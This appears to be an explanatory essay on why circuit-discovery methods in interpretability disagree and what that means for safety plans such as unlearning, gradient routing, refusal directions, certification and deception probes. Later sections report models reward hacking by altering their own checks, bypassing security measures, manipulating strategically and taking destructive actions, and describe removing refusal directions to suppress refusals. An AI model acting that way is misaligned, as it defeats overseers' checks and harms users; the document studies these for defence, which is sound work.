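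These results are compatible because an edge carries every signal that passes between two parts. A transfer test that keeps an edge keeps all of those signals, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that send different signals along the same edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for differences inside a part or between word positions. The shared core they found could therefore contain more than one mechanism, as we would expect if the units are wrong.

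### Whether circuits succeed on the same sentences

Mahale objects that circuits with different edges are not interchangeable, because they get different sentences right. In the GPT-2 grid, two circuits agreed on 60% of IOI sentences on average, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. To find out how much of this was chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the circuits' successes were unrelated. For circuits with accuracies a and b, pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helps predict which ones another will get right.

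However, a third of these circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits of that size are right about 51% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits with near-chance accuracy will succeed on different sentences whatever mechanism they came from. Their low kappa reflects their failure at the task and isn't evidence about whether working circuits compute the same thing.

The largest circuits have the opposite problem. They are right about 95% of the time, so they would agree on about 90.5% of sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of only 0.16, while the same agreement between two circuits with 50% accuracy would give 0.84. Kappa also depends on very few sentences when mistakes are rare. If two circuits each get 5 sentences out of 100 wrong, kappa is −0.05 when they share no mistakes and 0.37 when they share two. Kappa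 also doesn't measure whether the circuits reached their 90 or more shared correct answers in the same way.

Circuits with 10 or 10,000 edges make up 60% of the total. Mahale's best evidence comes from the sizes in between, where kappa also stays below 0.05. Circuits that do the task moderately well therefore seem to fail on different sentences. But even at these sizes, the comparison includes circuits found with different ablations, corrupted sentences and objectives, so the searches may have had different targets.

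Bayat Makou and colleagues also report low kappa for their circuits. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of sequences, but kappa was only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band. The lower kappa within a band is odd. One possible reason is that circuits from the same band came from separate draws with different test sequences, so the comparison may not have matched identical sequences.

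The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits from one method, all of which retain most of the model's accuracy, do about equally well on average across kinds of input. Mahale shows that circuits from thousands of settings, many of which fail, make different mistakes. Two circuits could share the core of a mechanism but differ in the extra edges that determine the output on the hardest sentences. They would then transfer well, but their kappa would be low.

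A better comparison would use only circuits that reach, say, 85% faithfulness under the same ablation. It would compare two circuits' logit differences on each sentence, not just whether they were right or wrong, so that sentences both get right would also count. It would then ablate the edges they share and, separately, the edges that only one of them has. If their logit differences rise and fall together across sentences and both circuits fail without the shared edges, they are probably versions of one mechanism. If each still works without the shared edges, the model probably has more than one way to do the task.

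## How much low agreement shows by itself

Suppose we know only that two methods returned different circuits for the same behaviour. This is weaker evidence against a small circuit if the methods would often disagree even when one exists. Three invented networks show that they could.

### Three invented networks

Each network has 1,000 edges. Two methods each return a list of the edges they rank highest, and their errors are independent.

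In the one-circuit network, 20 edges produce the whole behaviour, each contributing a twentieth. Each method returns 20 edges and has a 0.6 probability of including any given real one. As in the earlier calculation, the overlap is about 0.22, because the lists share about 7.2 edges out of 32.8. This assumes that each method fills the rest of its list with wrong edges. If it returned only the real edges it found, each list would have about 12 edges, and the overlap would be 7.2/16.8, or 0.43.

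The two-path network, the earlier example of redundancy, has two separate paths of 20 edges. Each method picks a path at random, so the overlap is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.5.

The equal-edge network is the earlier example of distributed computation, but with edges that are almost equal instead of exactly equal. Noise therefore determines which 100 edges each method ranks highest. The two lists share about 10 edges out of about 190 distinct edges in total, so the overlap is about 0.05.

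The equal-edge network has the lowest average overlap, but a low overlap can still be evidence against it. With lists of 100 edges, the equal-edge network gives an overlap of zero in fewer than one case in 10,000, while the two-path network does so half the time. An overlap of zero would therefore favour redundancy. With lists of only 20 edges, the equal-edge network gives an overlap of zero about two thirds of the time, so the same result would show very little.

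### What separates the networks

The spread of overlaps across many pairs of runs is a useful clue. In the one-circuit network, about three quarters of pairs have an overlap between 0.14 and 0.29. In the equal-edge network, most fall between 0.04 and 0.07. In the two-path network, every overlap is 0 or 1. If each method always returns the same path, its own runs will agree perfectly even when the two methods never agree with each other.

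Another clue is how overlap changes with circuit size. Suppose that in the one-circuit network each method ranks the 12 real edges it found first and the rest in random order. The table compares the resulting overlap with that in the equal-edge network, where it is always at chance.

| Edges in each list | One-circuit network | Equal-edge network |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
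| 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

In the one-circuit network, overlap starts far above chance and falls as the lists grow and fill with wrong edges, then rises once the lists are so long that they share many edges by chance. In the equal-edge network, overlap only rises as the lists grow. In the two-path network, overlap would jump to 1 at 40 edges if each method ranked the other path's edges next.

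Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI sentences given to GPT-2 small and found that plain EAP's circuits overlapped less as they included more edges. They treat this as evidence against a single mechanism, but overlap also falls with more edges in the one-circuit network, and it rises in the equal-edge network.

The clearest differences appear when we join the two circuits or remove them. The next table gives the share of the behaviour that remains. For the two-path network, we assume that the methods picked different paths.

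| Network | One circuit alone | Both joined | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-circuit | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Two-path | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal-edge | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Joining the circuits helps in both the one-circuit and the equal-edge network, so an improvement alone doesn't tell them apart, but a comparison with random circuits of the same size does. In the one-circuit network, the joined circuit has about 33 edges and produces 84% of the behaviour, while 33 random edges would produce about 3%. In the equal-edge network, the joined circuit does no better than any other 190 edges.

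Only the two-path network keeps working when either circuit is removed and fails when both are. Chen and colleagues' three-edge core fits this pattern only in part. GPT-2 small tolerated the loss of any one edge but fell to about 31% accuracy when any two were removed. Guessing between two names would give 50%, so removing two edges makes the model favour the wrong name, which is more than the loss of two backups would explain. Removal tests should report the logit difference as well as accuracy, to show whether the intervention removed the model's preference for the correct name or reversed it.

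### Agreement without a small circuit

High agreement doesn't prove that a small circuit exists. Suppose the contributions in the equal-edge network fall evenly from 0.0011 for the largest edge to 0.0009 for the smallest, and both methods measure them without error. The methods will return the same top 100 edges, for an overlap of 1, but those edges produce only 11% of the behaviour.

Real methods can also agree because they both select parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani studied circuits of heads and MLP blocks, ablating the parts that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Even these parts were mostly not specific to the task, since ablating them usually hurt other tasks about as much as the original task. Addition was the exception, as ablating its exclusive parts removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

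Addition was also the only task for which the neuron circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by more than 0.3. Yet Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic relies on thousands of neurons, each following a rough rule. So the amount of agreement between methods isn't a reliable guide to how few parts a behaviour relies on.

### How far to update

Suppose that low agreement is 70% likely if the behaviour is sparse, with at least one small circuit, and 95% likely if it is distributed. These numbers are invented, but 70% is not extreme, because both noisy methods and redundancy can produce low agreement in a sparse network. Starting from even odds,

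P(distributed | low agreement) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

Low agreement raises the probability of distributed computation from 50% to only 58%, because such agreement is about 1.36 times as likely (0.95/0.70) when the computation is distributed as when it is not. Low agreement on ten more tasks would not multiply the odds by 1.36 ten more times, because the same faults in the methods could cause all ten results.

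With these numbers, high agreement would be stronger evidence than low agreement. It would be 30% likely if the behaviour were sparse and 5% likely if it were distributed, so seeing it would lower the probability of distributed computation to 14%. But the 5% is for noisy methods. Precise methods would agree more often on distributed behaviours too, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a behaviour is sparse.

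Calling agreement "low" also leaves out how far it exceeds chance. If two methods each returned 20 edges from the equal-edge network, the probability that they shared at least seven would be below one in ten million, even though sharing seven gives an overlap of only 0.21. Li and Subramani's overlaps were also well above chance. Such overlaps count against a network with equal contributions and methods with independent errors, but not against a network whose contributions taper off gradually or methods that share a bias.

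*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying this kind of reasoning to individual circuits. A researcher would assign a prior probability to each candidate and update it after each intervention. If the experiments can't distinguish several candidates, the probability stays spread across them. The researcher would then choose the next experiment that is expected to reduce this uncertainty most.

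### Published tests

#### Testing a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests of a proposed circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
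- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should usually matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenter has added to it.

Together, these tests would distinguish the three invented networks. In the one-circuit network, the true circuit passes all of them. In the two-path network, no circuit can pass them all. A circuit with one path fails independence because the other path still does the task, and a circuit with both paths fails minimality because removing any one edge changes nothing. In the equal-edge network, every small circuit fails equivalence.

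Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Both circuits in compiled Tracr models passed all three. Of the two circuits in small transformers, the one for copying passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three.

These failures don't show that GPT-2 small lacks small circuits for those tasks. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges, and the IOI circuit about a fifth, with little effect on faithfulness. The equivalence test also rejects a circuit that scores slightly lower than the model on every sentence, even though it can pass one with large errors in both directions. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is limited evidence too, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests miss real differences.

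The IOI and greater-than circuits were also more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. If all edges contributed equally, a random 90% should preserve about 90% of the behaviour and be far more faithful than a small circuit. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 small's performance on these tasks doesn't depend equally on all its edges.

With interchange ablation, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that removal alone can't establish a circuit's quality. In Li and Subramani's study, however, the choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. When they removed circuits of heads and blocks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. Repeating a removal test with another ablation is therefore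 a useful check, but agreement between zero and mean ablation doesn't show that interchange ablation would agree.

#### Comparing all the scores

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores every edge by how much ablating it changes performance, then calculates the rank correlation between the scores for two versions of a task. Circuit stability is the average correlation across versions. This method doesn't require choosing a circuit size.

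Sun divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 versions according to how many digits each number had. Linking versions with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Problems whose first number was longer mostly fell into a different group from those whose second number was longer. For some pairs of versions, swapping the order of the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Two methods that seem to disagree about addition may therefore be giving different weight to different kinds of addition.

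Rank correlation has its own weakness, because it also counts the order of unimportant edges. Suppose two methods both put the 20 real edges of the one-circuit network at the top but rank the other 980 at random. Their top-20 circuits are identical, but their rank correlation is about 0.06. Researchers should report both the correlation and the overlap at several circuit sizes. Sun also points out that a model can carry out the same procedure through different edges, so low stability doesn't prove that the procedure changed.

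### The order of tests

Some tests are meaningless unless a circuit has already passed others. Removing two circuits, for example, shows little about redundancy if neither circuit can do the task. A researcher could proceed in this order:

1. Check that the prompts involve one behaviour, then give every method the same prompts, corrupted inputs, output measure, ablation and circuit size. Faithfulness won't reveal a mixture, since one circuit can score well on two different tasks, as the mixing experiments in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* showed. If agreement rises sharply after this step, the methods had been answering different questions.

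2. Run each method several times on new samples. If a method disagrees with itself as much as with the other method, noise is the likely cause. A less noisy method should then agree with itself more without losing faithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports this for CEAP, a variant of EAP-IG, whose circuits were generally at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful. If each method agrees with itself but not with the other, the cause may be a systematic bias or redundancy.

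3. Run the methods on models with known circuits and on copies of the model with random weights. Low agreement on models with a single small circuit favours the view that the methods are at fault. If a method finds equally good circuits in the random copies, its circuits are weak evidence about the trained model.

4. Plot faithfulness against circuit size, with random circuits for comparison, using the best available search. A small circuit that passes is strong evidence against distributed computation in those units. If every small circuit fails, go to step 6.

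5. If different small circuits pass, run transfer tests, then remove each circuit separately and both together. If the behaviour survives the loss of either circuit but not of both, the model is probably redundant. If the behaviour fails without the edges they share, the circuits are more likely to be noisy versions of one mechanism. A finding of no difference should state how small a difference the test could detect. Depending on the model, Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so it could easily miss smaller ones. If several circuits still fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them.

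6. If no small circuit passes, repeat steps 2 to 5 with neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights, fixing the units before choosing the behaviour. If small circuits appear and the methods agree on them, the original units were probably wrong. If every choice of units still requires a large circuit, under several ablations and with searches that succeed on models known to contain small ones, the best explanation is that no small circuit exists.

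## Safety plans that depend on locating a mechanism

A developer might want to remove a harmful behaviour from a model, certify that a dangerous mechanism is absent, or monitor the model while it runs. A regulator might want documentation of how the model reaches its decisions. Disagreement among circuit-finding methods matters more for some of these plans than for others, because they need different things:

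- Removal has to disable every circuit that can produce the behaviour by itself.
- Certification needs a search that would have found the mechanism if it existed.
- Monitoring needs one signal that is reliably present when the behaviour occurs.
- Documentation needs two competent analysts to reach the same account.

### Removing or editing a behaviour

Suppose a developer deletes the circuit that one method returned. The result depends on why the methods disagree:

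- If the methods are at fault, the deletion misses part of the real circuit and damages parts that do other work. A better method would fix this.
- If the model is redundant, even a perfect deletion fails, because another circuit still produces the behaviour.
- If the units are wrong, deleting heads or MLP blocks also removes unrelated abilities. Deleting neurons or features might do less damage.
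- If there is no small circuit, the developer has to change a large share of the model, and retraining is probably more practical than deletion.

Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's heads and MLP blocks often hurt other tasks about as much as that task. They see this as a warning that edits to whole weight matrices may have similar side effects, though they think it applies less to methods that change a direction in a model's activations.

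#### Editing facts

Researchers used to assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. To locate a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, the researchers added random noise to the words that name the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer. They then restored the original activations of five adjacent MLP blocks at a time and measured how much of that probability came back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

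At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, edits worked slightly less well on the facts that seemed to be stored there (correlation −0.13). Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for location to predict. Still, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models. Location predicted success somewhat when they changed the editing problem to resemble the location test, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by location.

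Overwriting a fact is also easier than removing it. An edit only has to give a new answer a higher score than the old one, and the old fact can stay in the model. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can control the answer, but not that the model stored the fact there.

#### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. One test is to retrain the model on the removed topic and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They tried to remove biology from one model with an unlearning method called RMU. For comparison, they trained another model without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The RMU model took 50 training steps to match the original model's performance on biology, while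 the model that had never seen the articles took 350. RMU had therefore suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another unlearning method, MaxEnt, in a model with 800 million parameters. Retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed the unlearning.

Neither method deletes a circuit, so these results don't directly test removal by circuit. But the retraining test would also be useful for checking circuit deletion. If a developer deletes one circuit and a second or a suppressed copy survives, retraining should bring the behaviour back quickly, even if nobody knows where the remaining circuit is.

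### Training a capability into a chosen place

Gradient routing avoids the search for a circuit by deciding during training where a capability will go. In the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They then trained the model differently on three groups of articles:

- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model made predictions, but training changed only the reserved parts.
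- On a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parts, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, they trained the whole model normally.

After training, the reserved parts were set to zero. The model then took 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the model that had never seen the articles needed to learn it. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

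The third group can contain biology that the labels missed. To measure how much unlabelled material leaks outside the reserved parts, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then tried to remove Spanish. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked.

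The proposed explanation is absorption, meaning that once the reserved parts specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes those parts too. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny.

Roland and colleagues tested a related method in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate module to each MLP block for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module worked about as well as leaving its topic out of the training data, at every model size.

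Removable modules worked better than filtering when half the training data was unlabelled. Roland and colleagues measured how much a model still knew about the removed topics by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance on them. That share was 60% with removable modules and 85% with filtering. General language skills also help a model predict specialist text, so 60% doesn't mean that the model kept most of its specialist knowledge.

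#### Removing a behaviour instead of knowledge

Safety plans often target behaviours, which are harder to label than topics. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing against reward hacking, which means earning rewards in ways the model's developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, and the model returned both its answer and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by making the check always pass, removing one of the rules, or changing the puzzle. An automated monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

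Penalising the cheating that the monitor caught taught the model to remove a rule instead, on about 26% of puzzles. Gradient routing left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which parts of the model to train. Flagged answers changed only a removable set of added neurons, while other answers changed both that set and a permanent one. Before the removable set was deleted, the model made the check always pass on up to 38% of puzzles. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

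This is weaker evidence about undetected behaviour than it seems, because the model was already earning its reward through the kind of cheating the monitor caught, and other kinds never became common during training. In some smaller experiments, though, undetected cheating did occur during training, and removing the added neurons still suppressed it.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding examples. Half of the examples contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the model did so on none of 99 tasks, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. The researchers trained only one model per method, and the results were less clear when the models weren't prompted to cheat. The method can also fail if what the removable neurons learn from labelled cheating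 doesn't carry over to other kinds of cheating.

#### What this avoids

Gradient routing trains a capability into a removable part of the model, so it doesn't require an ordinary model to have a small circuit for that capability. The capability can be spread across thousands of neurons, as long as they are in the removable part. Redundancy is a problem only if a second copy forms outside that part, and developers can check for one by retraining the model after removal.

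The method's main requirement is labelled examples of what to remove, so nobody can use it against a behaviour they haven't thought of. Roland and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate an unwanted capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

Gradient routing also has to happen during training, which makes it hard to apply to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to apply it to existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of many MLP blocks called experts. The method trains new experts on the hazardous material, then trains the original experts on general text with the new ones switched off, so that their hazardous knowledge fades. But attention heads and any experts that process every word stay frozen, so this training can't erase knowledge stored there.

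### Whether refusal has one direction or several

Many safety interventions target a direction in a model's activations instead of a circuit. The best-known example is refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction suppressed refusal and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. If r is a direction of length 1 and x is an activation, the two interventions are

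adding: x′ = x + αr

removing: x′ = x − (x · r)r

where α sets the strength.

Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. It found sets of up to five directions in all the models tested. Finding one direction that controls refusal therefore doesn't show that it is the only one. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated refusal from the recognition of harm. A jailbreak can suppress a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

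Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused, although the wording of the refusals varied with the direction. At the strengths they chose, models refused nearly everything, which would hide differences between directions, but the pattern was the same at weaker strengths.

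Removing directions gave much more varied results. The table shows the share of correctly refused prompts that a model no longer refused after the removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

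The low figures for general safety are hard to reconcile with another finding by Joad and colleagues, that removing that direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds. But removing the mixed direction, which is also a single direction, stopped most refusals. This fits their analysis of SAE features, which found that different kinds of refusal share a core of features and each adds some of its own.

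Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, and removing it tests whether refusal depends on it. Many directions pass the first test, but far fewer pass the second. A developer trying to remove a harmful behaviour would face the same problem, because removing a direction that reliably triggers the behaviour may not stop it. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed, which resembles the self-repair seen in circuits.

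### Certifying that a mechanism is absent

Certification is the most demanding plan because a failed search is evidence of absence only if the search usually succeeds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and that a search finds such a mechanism 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

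A second search with the same success rate would lower the figure from 4.3% to 1.7% if its errors were independent of the first search's, but would not change it if both searches had the same blind spots. Disagreement can therefore be useful, because methods that make different mistakes cover more of the model together.

If the methods are at fault, developers could plant known mechanisms in test models, then measure and improve how often the methods find them. Redundant circuits would make detection easier, because finding any one harmful circuit is enough to refuse a certificate. If heads and MLP blocks are the wrong units, a harmful mechanism could sit inside ones that appear in every task's circuit, and a list of parts wouldn't reveal it. If there is no small circuit, a search for one would find nothing whether or not the model had the harmful behaviour, so the certificate would provide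 no evidence that the behaviour was absent.

A more basic problem, whichever explanation is right, is that the circuit-finding methods compared here all need inputs on which the behaviour occurs, because they measure how interventions change it. They can't be applied to a harmful behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody has tested, and anyone who can produce the behaviour already knows that the model isn't safe.

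For related reasons, Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He considers it one useful layer of defence among several, but not a way to prove that a model is safe.

### Monitoring

A monitor doesn't need to find the whole mechanism. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A probe can be useful even if nobody knows which parts of the model produced the signal, so errors in circuit-finding methods matter little. It can read any direction in the activations, not just individual heads or neurons. If two circuits can produce the same behaviour, a probe that reads only one may miss the other, but a probe placed after both could detect either.

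Distributed computation can be easy to monitor. Suppose the activation of each of 1,000 neurons rises by a tenth of a standard deviation when a model lies, and their noise is independent. A single neuron's activation would be higher for a random lie than for a random honest answer only 53% of the time. The sum of all 1,000 activations would rise by 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2 of its own standard deviations, and it would be higher for the lie 99% of the time. A developer who wanted to remove the behaviour would still have to intervene on all 1,000 neurons.

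#### Probes for deception

Probes have to work on kinds of deception that were not in their training data. *Rift* (2026) reported that a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer between model families and between ways of eliciting lies was less reliable, with an average score of 0.82. The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so a probe could partly be detecting length. Making the lengths equal gave mixed results for transfer between model families.

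*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) examines whether probes transfer between lies that a model is told to tell and lies it tells unprompted. Researchers can easily produce instructed lies for training, but a monitor mainly has to catch unprompted ones. The paper cites evidence from Natarajan and colleagues that different types of deception can have different representations, although some overlap heavily. It also found that the directions that detect deception are not always the ones that control it. A good probe may therefore be a poor guide to what to edit, just as the location of a fact in a model is a poor guide to where to change it.

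#### What laboratories use

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model. Attribution graphs are the closest of the three to circuits. The other two are sparse autoencoder features, used directly, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

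Anthropic relied heavily on features to examine Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 as its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which selected features were unusually active. This turned up cases of strategic manipulation and of the model bypassing security measures. Anthropic also trained a version of the model to describe activations in words. That version can make up descriptions, so the company gave more weight to ideas that recurred across many positions in the text.

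In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while taking them. However, when Anthropic announced the model, it based its main alignment claim, that misaligned behaviour was rare, on an automated behavioural assessment.

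Google DeepMind researchers have reported using probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. They found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, so they had to redesign the probes.

Feature monitoring and probes can work even when researchers don't agree on a circuit. But they may miss behaviours that don't activate the signals researchers chose, so they are better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out.

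### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Mahale quotes the relevant parts from the version in force in August 2026. Providers must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms (Annex IV, point 2(b)) and assess which technical measures would help people interpret its outputs (point 2(e)). Article 86(1) also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

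None of these passages mentions circuits, so unstable circuits don't make compliance impossible. The problem arises if a provider presents one circuit as evidence of how its system works, and another competent analyst could have filed a contradictory account. Mahale found that two defensible analyses of one small model usually gave different descriptions, and proposes a test for whether such a description is stable enough to file:

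π* ≥ 1 − α

Here π* is the share of defensible analyses that give the most common description, and α is the disagreement the regulator will accept. The provider has to list the choices a competent analyst could defend, and has to publish the fixed rules that turn a circuit into a description. If the regulator accepts 20% disagreement, π* has to be at least 80%. It was only 41% for the technical description and 73% for the simplest statement to an affected person, even though that statement had just two possible versions.

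The test measures agreement but not accuracy. In Mahale's data, every circuit of 10,000 edges received the same description, so a provider who fixed the size at 10,000 would pass. But all random circuits with 1,000 or more edges also received a single description. A regulator should therefore require the description to be more stable than one based on random circuits of the same size, and check that it predicts what the system does.

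If faulty methods cause the disagreement, regulators could wait for better ones or standardise the settings. Mahale found that standardising any one setting wasn't enough, and a common standard could also lead analysts to the same error. If the model is redundant, an honest provider would describe all the circuits found in its filing and state that more may exist. If the units are wrong, different units might make the accounts agree. If no small circuit exists, the provider could describe rules that many parts follow, or the system's tested behaviour, instead of naming a few parts.

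### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

The disagreement also affects a debate about the aims of interpretability research. In late 2025, Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, defended ambitious interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks completely enough to explain how they work. Gao argued that a model's behaviour may not distinguish between important hypotheses, such as whether it is aligned or only pretending to be. Understanding the mechanism could distinguish between them, much as a debugger gives a programmer more information than a program's printed output. Gao also expects understanding to carry over better to future models than methods that merely work on current ones.

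Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach at about the same time. They thought ambitious reverse-engineering had progressed too slowly, and proposed starting from a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method that might solve it, and measuring the result on a task. For example, if a probe detects harmful requests well, researchers can use it without knowing the circuit behind it.

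An ambitious researcher could reply that a task measures success only on cases where someone knows the right answer. Nobody has labelled examples from a future model that deceives in a new way, and a probe that works on instructed lies may fail on that model. This is a serious objection to relying on probes for certification, but less serious for monitoring, where a probe that catches some problems is better than no probe.

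A pragmatic researcher could reply that ambitious interpretability currently has the same problem. Researchers have spent years on IOI in GPT-2 small and still disagree about its circuit, although the task is simple and the model is tiny by current standards. Weight-sparse models are easier to explain, but much less capable than leading models. An incomplete explanation might also give false confidence.

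Which approach is more promising depends on why the methods disagree. If the main problem is faulty methods or the wrong units, ambitious research could lead to much better circuits. If the cause is redundancy, a complete account would be longer, but researchers could still write one. If important behaviours have no small circuit, reverse-engineering would have to find rules that cover many parts at once, while probes could keep working without such rules. Gradient routing fits neither approach neatly, because it is not meant to explain an ordinary model but still gives developers a known place to intervene.
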